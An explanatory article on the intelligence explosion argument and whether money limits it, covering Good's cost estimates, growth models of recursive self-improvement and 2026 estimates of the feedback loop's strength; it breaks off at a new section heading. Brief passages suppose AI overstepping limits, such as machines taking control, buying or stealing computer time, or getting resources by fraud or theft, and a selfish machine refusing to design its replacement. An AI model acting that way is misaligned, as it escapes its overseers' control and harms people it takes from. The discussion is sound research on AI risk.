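# The intelligence explosion argument and whether a lack of money would stop it

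## What the argument says and where money enters it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI faster and faster, until the best machines far surpass human beings. This would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and those do the next round of research better. Some economists use the term only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, but most writers on AI use it in the looser sense above.

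A common objection is that an intelligence explosion would cost money, since AI runs on chips, chips are made in factories, and somebody has to pay for both. A common reply is that computing power and intelligence are enough, and that money is a detail. But the statistician who first set out the argument gave a price for the machine each time he returned to the subject.

### Good's three versions

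Irving John Good was a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), sets out the argument in a few sentences near the end. Once people have a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", they can use it to design a better one. An "explosion" follows, machines take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody needs to work. Good thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. His figure was large for its day, a thousand times the $100,000 grant that, according to the same lecture, the perceptron's inventor, Frank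 Rosenblatt, had attracted for future work.

Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) described the route to an intelligence explosion in terms of cost. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but spending a small percentage on top of that would produce "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than it ever had.

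Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, transcribes his cost estimate as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good called the machine cheap at that price. He based the figure on the number of parts in the human cortex, which has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals). A machine built on that plan would need a great deal of equipment. He added that his estimate might be too high, because electronic components would run about a million times faster than neurons.

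The version people quote came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

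Many writers leave that last condition out. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends his quotation of the passage at the last invention, and Salvaggio (2026), in the sceptical article *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stops a sentence earlier. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains of this habit and takes the condition as evidence that Good knew control might fail. Good's price is sometimes left out too. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the 1959 passage with an ellipsis in place of the hundred million dollars. A reader who knows only the shortened versions could easily conclude that Good had worried about neither control nor cost.

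Good made docility a condition of the machine being the last invention people need to make, but not of the explosion itself, which by his reasoning would also happen with a disobedient machine. He grew more pessimistic about the machine with age. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

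### What Good thought the machine was worth

Good devoted part of the 1965 paper to the machine's value because, he said, its cost would be very large. He was partly answering an economic objection from the scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost.

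Like the argument about the baby Newton, this assumes that most of the cost of building intelligence comes in reaching the human level, and that going further costs little. Good had little support for this beyond the comparison with brains. In a note to his 1962 essay, he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as firms and countries can, though he thought there were better explanations for the limits of human intelligence.

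Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", though Good allowed that it might instead do harm on the same scale. Simulating every neuron in a brain at ten dollars apiece would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, and even this might be hard to raise "without first building the machine".

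So Good had already noticed that the demonstration that would persuade funders needed their money first. But he expected that by about 1980, the achievements of people working closely with computers would encourage large grants for further development, so that partial success would pay for the next attempt. This is an early sketch of today's economic feedback loop, in which better AI attracts money that buys the means to improve AI further.

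Good's dates were wrong. Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 Good had moved his forecast to about 1994, give or take ten years. The wrong dates and prices are a reason to distrust his sense of costs, but they don't affect his reasoning, because neither were premises of the argument.

### The argument in six steps

People who discuss the intelligence explosion today usually have a longer argument in mind than the one Good made. Laid out in full, it runs like this:

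1. Machines reach human level at designing machines. (Good)
2. They design machines better than themselves. (Good)
3. The process accelerates. (Good in outline; later writers made it precise)
4. The resulting machines far surpass people. (Good)
5. Such a machine pursues goals of its own. (added later)
6. It obtains what it needs to reach them. (added later)

Good's 1965 wording doesn't separate the early steps, because by his definition the machine already far surpasses everyone before it designs anything. Chalmers separates them into three claims: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and if so, there will soon be AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. A reader can therefore accept one claim and reject the next.

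On the third step, Good said only that progress would be explosively fast. A stricter version, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, gives a timetable. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and the researchers who achieve this are themselves programs running on the computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and an endless series of doublings fits into four years. Physical limits would cut the series short. Chalmers points out that either speed or intelligence could explode without the other. Whether each improvement comes faster than the last depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

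The fifth and sixth steps have forerunners. In 1951 Turing said that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control", a remark that Muehlhauser includes in a timeline of early ideas. Good imagined a selfish machine that refused to design its own replacement, and thought one could get round this by letting it improve itself instead. But he used neither idea as a step in his argument. The modern form of these steps owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued for two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources.

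The first four steps do not imply the last two. A machine could far surpass people at every intellectual task and still do only what its owners asked. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) accordingly assesses three claims separately: that people will build human-level AI, that an explosion will probably follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

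### Designing is not building

As far as money is concerned, the weak point in Good's paragraph is the move from "could" to "would". An ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, since design is an intellectual activity, but building it is a different kind of activity. A design for a new chip is a file, and turning it into chips takes a factory, materials, electricity and people who agree to do the work.

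Chalmers deals with this gap by adding the words "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination, or a deliberate ban. Chalmers notes that it is hard to say whether a shortage of resources counts as a defeater. One can say that the machine had the capacity to build its successor but circumstances prevented it, or that a machine without the resources never had the capacity. The choice makes little difference for Chalmers's purposes, but it matters a good deal for the objection from money. On the first reading, a shortage of funds is a defeater, so it would not refute the argument, but the argument also does not show that the money will be available.

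The gap is narrower for software. A better training method needs no factory, and once someone has found it, copying it costs almost nothing. But finding it takes experiments, which require computing power.

### Two questions about money

"It would cost too much" can mean that developers need ever more money to keep improving AI, and that improvement stops when investors stop paying. This objection applies to the first four steps. It can also mean that the finished machine would need money to do anything in the world and has none, which is an objection to the sixth step.

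Whether the developers run out of money and whether a lack of money would stop the machine they build are separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the other. Suppose a company's investors stop funding it while its systems are still worse than its own engineers at research. Then no very capable machine exists, and the question of what it could afford doesn't arise. If the investors instead stop a year after the company has built a machine that far surpasses people, the bankruptcy comes too late to prevent the machine, and the outcome depends on what it can do with the equipment around it. If the money never runs out and the machine does only what its owners ask, they pay its bills and it needs no funds of its own.

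The reply that computing power and intelligence are enough has the same ambiguity. It can mean that better algorithms would let developers keep making progress on the chips they already own, or that a sufficiently intelligent machine with enough chips could get whatever else it needed. Evidence that algorithms are improving quickly supports the first claim but gives very little support to the second.

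Good discussed money for both the developers and the machine without separating the two. He worried about whether developers could raise a thousandth of a Keynes. He also remarked that a machine could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment", but did not say who would pay for the equipment.

The argument does not always assume a growing budget. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) worked out a schedule assuming investment of $10 million a year. On that schedule, AI greatly surpasses the human scientific community at about the point where 10,000 machines, each equivalent to a human brain, cost $100 million, or ten years' investment. Falling computing prices, rather than rising spending, make that many machines affordable.

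### What the money buys

Money is a claim on other people's goods and work. A developer with a billion dollars can train a model only by paying people who own chips, generate power or put up buildings, and those people have to be willing and able to supply what it needs. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, a second billion may only raise the price of the same chips.

A company can also lack money without lacking chips. Chips it has already paid for keep running after its funding ends, as long as they have electricity. An agent can also sometimes get goods or work without paying, through gifts, persuasion, fraud or theft. A shortage of money and a shortage of chips are therefore different obstacles, though each can lead to the other.

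The most important physical input here is compute, short for computing power. Developers use it in three ways. They use *training compute* to produce a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast quantity of data. They use *experimental compute* to test ideas, usually in smaller training runs, and learn which are worth using at full scale. They use *inference compute* to run the finished model, whether for customers or for their own research.

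The same chips can often do all three jobs. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, starts from an estimate that training a human-level system costs far more than running it. On that estimate, whoever trained the first such system could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number is old, depends on one framework, and would be smaller if each copy needed long computations to do its work. Still, if training costs far more than running, a developer that has bought a training cluster has already paid for the chips to run a large artificial workforce.

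A model's capability depends on both compute and *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If researchers find a method that halves the compute required, a developer can train an equally capable model on half the compute, or use the full amount and get a result that would previously have taken twice as much. Good's request for a successor "far more economical and larger" covers both factors, since a larger machine requires more spending on equipment and a more economical one gets more out of equipment already bought. In 2010, Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck on the way to human-level AI was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

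The more strongly research depends on compute, the more a shortage would hurt it. Economists measure this dependence as *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If 1 per cent more compute yields 0.4 per cent more research, the elasticity is 0.4, and doubling the compute yields about 32 per cent more research (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). With an elasticity close to zero, developers who could no longer afford new chips would hardly notice the difference in their research. With an elasticity of 1, each percentage point lost from the growth of the chip supply would take about a point off the growth of research output. The elasticity can also change over time. For example, if a laboratory multiplies its researchers a hundredfold by running copies of a model, they may spend most of their time waiting to use the same chips.

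## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. He left open how much better it would be and how long the work would take, and an explosion depends on both. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself. After 49 steps, the newest machine is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. Chalmers considers a case of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, but none is more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first.

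In a later reply to critics, Chalmers repeats a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Hardly anyone would expect that to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague may not turn out pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and a human brain can only take in so much. Good's argument has the same form, so it is more convincing only if designing machines brings better returns than training teachers.

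### Research effort against harder ideas

Economists have a simple way of writing down what those returns depend on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and apply it to AI. In its usual form the model is:

rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort produces only twice the progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

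Dividing both sides by A turns the rate of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers and a β above zero, growth slows as A rises. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 30 per cent. This is normal for technology. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research.

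Now let AI supply the effort. Assume that the stock of chips is fixed, that AI systems running on those chips do all the research, and that doubling A doubles the amount of research they do. L then rises in step with A, and in suitable units the two are equal. Putting A in the place of L gives:

growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without more chips or people. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. So progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

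### Timetables from the same first doubling

Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 2^(β−λ) months.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | under 9 hours | 24 months | 24 months |
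| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3 months | 70 months | 93 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months | no limit |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 48 months | 242 months | no limit |

The totals in the last column are sums of geometric series. When λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. When λ − β is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the total is 24 months. This matches Solomonoff's timetable, except that the first doubling takes one year instead of two.

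In this model, progress that fades slows down but never stops. Even in the bottom row, efficiency doubles ten times in 20 years, which multiplies it about a thousandfold.

Near the threshold, it would also be hard to tell which row applied. If λ − β were 0.05, the second doubling would take 11.6 months instead of 12, and anyone measuring AI progress would attribute the difference to noise. But that series would also reach infinity, after about 29 years.

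### Why the doublings would end

The top two rows of the table end in infinite efficiency, which is impossible because it would mean training a capable model with no computation. The formula gives this result only because it treats λ and β as constants, and there is no reason to expect them to stay constant over even a thousandfold improvement.

Some kinds of algorithm have little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels are 50 per cent efficient today, their efficiency can at most double. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

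Overall progress can also be limited by a part of the process that AI cannot improve. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can only improve one of them. Halving the compute for that step saves a quarter of the total. Cutting it by a factor of a million saves almost half, and further improvements save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model training than others, causing "growth spurts" in which progress accelerates, then stalls once the less improved parts account for most of the compute. They expect AI to help most where testing results takes few resources, such as reducing the compute needed to run finished models, and less where testing takes more, such as finding better model architectures.

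In the top row of the table, the eleventh doubling takes under nine hours, but developers need far longer to train and test a large model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a similar model that includes the time it takes for an improvement in AI to lead to better research. Once research is fast enough, this delay limits the pace, and more effort cannot speed up the feedback beyond a fixed exponential rate unless the development cycle gets shorter. Burtsev also adds a finite frontier, a level of capability that a given research approach cannot pass. As a system nears it, progress becomes so hard that the acceleration always ends, though a major scientific advance could move the frontier out.

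Extrapolations of accelerating growth have been wrong before. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes that world population grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century, and that a famous 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. It is now 2026, and population growth has been slowing for decades.

Acceleration can be dangerous or important even if efficiency has a ceiling. With λ − β at 0.2, a developer would reach a ceiling of a thousand times today's efficiency in less than six years. How much the acceleration matters depends on how far the ceiling is above the starting point, and the growth model gives no information about that.

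### The general condition

Assuming that research effort rises one for one with efficiency favours the intelligence explosion argument. At first AI does only part of the research. If total effort is the sum of human and AI work, and AI does a tenth of it, a 1 per cent increase in AI's work raises the total by only 0.1 per cent. A more efficient algorithm also helps research only indirectly, because it makes models more capable and those models then have to speed up the research.

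Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate links in a chain. Write Ȧ for the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, C for AI capability, and ε(X, Y) for the elasticity of X with respect to Y. Progress in algorithmic efficiency then accelerates by itself when:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on new progress, which is 1 − β in the Jones model. It would exceed one only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that the growth rate rose even with a fixed number of human researchers. The second term is the loop through capability, where the elasticities multiply because each link acts on the output of the one before. If their product equals λ, the condition becomes 1 − β + λ > 1, which is the earlier condition that λ > β.

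Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.5, that 1 per cent more efficiency yields 0.8 per cent more capability, and that 1 per cent more capability speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows down. If better research agents raise the research speed-up from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, the total becomes 1.06 and growth speeds up. Because the two links are multiplied, the loop adds little if either is very weak, even if the other is strong.

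This is why Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably". A machine that can do all AI research makes the loop possible, but diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still keep the total below one. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity and call the weaker phenomenon self-sustaining acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration would lead to an explosion if the elasticities never changed, but they probably will, so AI progress could accelerate for some years and then slow down.

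The condition holds chips and human researchers fixed, so it is a test of whether AI progress could speed up without a growing budget. A total below one does not mean that progress must slow down. It means that progress slows down unless somebody keeps adding chips or researchers, and that costs money. (Loops that run through revenue, in which better AI pays for the chips, add further terms to the condition.)

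A single large purchase doesn't move a developer across the threshold. In the simple model, buying enough chips to double the research effort shortens every doubling by the same proportion, so the ratio of each doubling time to the next doesn't change. Burtsev, who independently derived the same kind of threshold, stresses this point. He uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is the strength of the feedback from better AI to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the Jones-type model it equals λ/β. When it is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and when it is below one, the effects of the improvement die away.

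Fast progress is poor evidence that progress is self-amplifying. A developer that spends heavily can improve its models very quickly with a reproduction number below one, while a developer with a number just above one may show nothing unusual for years. Burtsev adds that several laboratories can cross the threshold together even when none does so alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.6 from its rival's, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. The number for the pair is then 1.2.

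Even if the condition holds, it concerns only algorithmic efficiency, and the other capabilities people care about may not improve as fast. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to be part of the feedback loop, so AI could quickly become very good at optimising training code while improving much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check. Chalmers had made a similar point about Good's argument, which depends on one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and on a correlation between it and the capacities people care about, such as doing science or waging war. He thought the correlation would be strong enough to make an explosion interesting, but called its extent an open question.

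### Does more intelligence bring better design?

Philosophers had debated much the same threshold in terms of intelligence. Chalmers argues that machines somewhat more intelligent than people could lead, through repeated improvement, to machines far more intelligent than people. The first machine more intelligent than the best human would exceed its creator by some ratio. If every machine can design one that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, then enough generations will reach any level, such as a hundred times human intelligence. The crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

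The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can converge to a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each step as at least a fixed size δ, so the steps cannot shrink below that size. That is correct, but Chalmers accepts that one can still question whether the next machine can exist. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue, admitted that he had no conclusive argument for it, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

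Proportionate gains are not enough for acceleration in the economists' sense. If each generation is 10 per cent better than the last and takes just as long to design, growth is exponential but its rate stays constant, as when λ equals β. Chalmers argues that the later steps would come quickly because the machines would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that fairly small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the very beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been used up, so it cannot show that high returns would last through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that the example conflates intelligence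 with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These objections seem right.

Chalmers has a stronger case for doubting that humans are close to the highest intelligence possible, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop there. Even if returns do diminish, he argues, a machine only modestly more intelligent than people, but fast enough to do the work of the Manhattan Project in a second, would still be far beyond us. Such a machine would need a lot of fast hardware. Chalmers grants that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy. He expects there to be enough energy for many generations of machines, but says only that "something similar" goes for financial resources.

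In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) recast the proportionality thesis as a question about investment: how much extra intelligence does an AI get back when it uses its intelligence to obtain more or faster computers, or to find better algorithms? He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The important number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. It rose that slowly only because a few of the neutrons came from delayed decays. With the same k but only immediate neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

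Yudkowsky describes three cases, using k loosely for the return on reinvested intelligence:

- With k below one, AI fizzles. Each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one of him, and it might not be worth the cost of building them.
- With k slightly above one, AI burns steadily. Growth stays roughly exponential, as the world economy has for decades, though perhaps at a much higher rate. No single AI contributes more than a small part of the total.
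- With k well above one and quick returns, AI explodes. It rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on computers that already exist, and becomes far more intelligent before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue for an explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from its ape-like ancestors, which suggests that gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder. And throughout the growth since the invention of farming, people have been unable to put the proceeds into bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison heavily oversimplified. The point about brains is better because human history lacked this feedback loop, but we can't infer how strong the loop is from the fact that it exists.

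### The lesson of Moore's law

Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating growth. That seems fair, although the burden is much lighter for a few years of acceleration than for growth that carries machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. His main argument against such growth is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad argues that using AI to do the research would not solve this, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who or what is looking for them.

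One of his main examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace only by using far more people and money.

Bostrom had drawn the opposite lesson from Moore's law. The working-paper version of Thorstad's article, Thorstad (2022), *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines the model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In that model, the rate of improvement equals optimisation power (the design effort that goes into a system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Under the same assumption about effort, Bostrom also considers a case in which a system twice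 as intelligent is twice as easy to improve, and intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. This second case is the top row of the table above, with λ equal to one and β equal to zero. Bostrom supports it by supposing that AI systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, and that doubling the number of transistors does not mean doubling intelligence.

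Both replies are sound, but the first weakens the argument less than it seems to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings of transistor count, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is only a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort was therefore enough for about five doublings of transistor count, which makes λ about five times β in the Jones-type model. If the chips had been doing the research, with effort doubling whenever the transistor count did, effort would have grown about five times as fast as it needed to for steady progress, and progress would have accelerated. Thorstad's own example of ideas getting harder to find is therefore on the accelerating side of the threshold, if research effort really does keep pace with the hardware.

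That assumption is very doubtful. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but as Thorstad remarks, few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. His second reply is therefore the important one. If research ability rises much more slowly than the computing behind it, the self-improvement loop could fail even though ideas are getting harder to find only slowly.

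### Chess and computational complexity

Thorstad cites evidence that ability rises more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in each.

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Edward Felten dismissed the idea of growth to infinity because almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially for long. In his next post on the Princeton CITP blog, in January 2018, he considered slower explosions, using chess as an example. Computer players improved along a nearly straight line for over 30 years on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing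 machines were like chess in this respect. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, a machine a million times as intelligent as the first one improves only twice as fast as a machine a thousand times as intelligent. Intelligence after time T then grows like T × log T, barely faster than a straight line.

Felten treats whether designing machines is like chess in this respect as a question for computational complexity theory, the study of how much more one can achieve with more computing resources. He finds the resemblance very plausible but does not claim to know. If it holds, no fixed advantage in λ can sustain the explosion, because research effort grows more and more slowly compared with intelligence, and the total in the general condition drops below one and stays there.

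Whether improvement appears to speed up depends on the scale used to measure it. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. A program that gains 100 points every two years is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers saw this difficulty in his own argument, noting that an explosion on any measure of intelligence disappears on a logarithmic version of that measure. The growth model avoids the problem because it is based on how much faster research goes when AI gets better, which a chess rating can't show and which doesn't depend on how intelligence is scored.

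In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern disputes nearly every step of the argument from complexity. The essay addresses versions by the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold rather than Felten's. Roughly, the argument is that the problems an intelligent agent has to solve are so hard that even huge increases in computing power let it solve only slightly larger ones. Solving these would bring only slightly greater rewards, the argument goes, so superhuman AI would change little.

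Results in complexity theory usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases of a problem, but in practice an approximate solution to a typical case is often enough. Finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is famously intractable, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. The theory also leaves out constant factors by design, so two agents can face the same steep growth in difficulty while one works thousands of times faster than the other. Small advantages can also decide a competition. By Elo ratings, a leading chess program of 2016 would be expected to take about 94 per cent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which would make it nearly certain to win a five-game match.

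Gwern's best example is the brain. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a cat about 760 million. Gwern thinks the extra neurons surely brought diminishing returns, but humans still came to run the planet. The conclusion also doesn't require endless growth, because improvements may stop well above the human level, and AI at that level could still be dangerous.

These replies rebut the claim that superhuman AI would make little difference. They give much less support to the claim that AI progress would accelerate, which Felten denied. Felten and the replies could both be right, because machines might improve at a steady or even slowing pace and still become far more capable than people. In that case, the third of the argument's six steps would be false and the fourth true.

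Gwern also points out that an AI facing diminishing returns can use more computing power, whereas Naam's calculations assume a fixed amount. If each improvement takes ten times as much computation as the last, progress can continue as long as the supply of computers grows tenfold each time. But then the acceleration is no longer self-sustaining, and somebody has to pay for the additional computers.

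## How strong the self-improvement loop is today

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tried to estimate how close AI development is to self-sustaining acceleration. Their estimates of the self-improvement loop's strength range from a tenth of what is needed to slightly more than enough.

### What one more point of capability has to do

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They treat human researchers, AI researchers and experiments as parts of a single quantity, research effort, and rewrite the threshold condition as a product of three factors:

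return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. On the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, both roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. For the last factor, they take the slope of ECI against training compute across many models and assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. The slope is about 6.5, so one more point takes 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, more efficiency. (These percentages are differences in logarithms, which are close to ordinary percentages when they are small.)

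If the return is 1, increasing efficiency by 15 per cent takes 15 per cent more research effort. The loop therefore passes the threshold if a model that is one point better raises research effort by more than 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly check this against recent history. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 per cent per point. That would give the loop a little over half the strength it needs to meet the threshold, which would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

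Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it measures how much faster people do their own work, which is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a company divides its budget efficiently, that share is also the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour. Making labour four times as productive would then multiply research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That comes to 3 per cent per point, a fifth of the threshold.

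However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the figure for those points would be about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use to researchers. They also cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models.

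The threshold is uncertain because it depends on estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and the choice among them can reverse the conclusion. The table uses their other assumptions, including that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
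| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same 9 per cent is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year since coding agents came into use, which would raise the threshold.

### If AI did all the research
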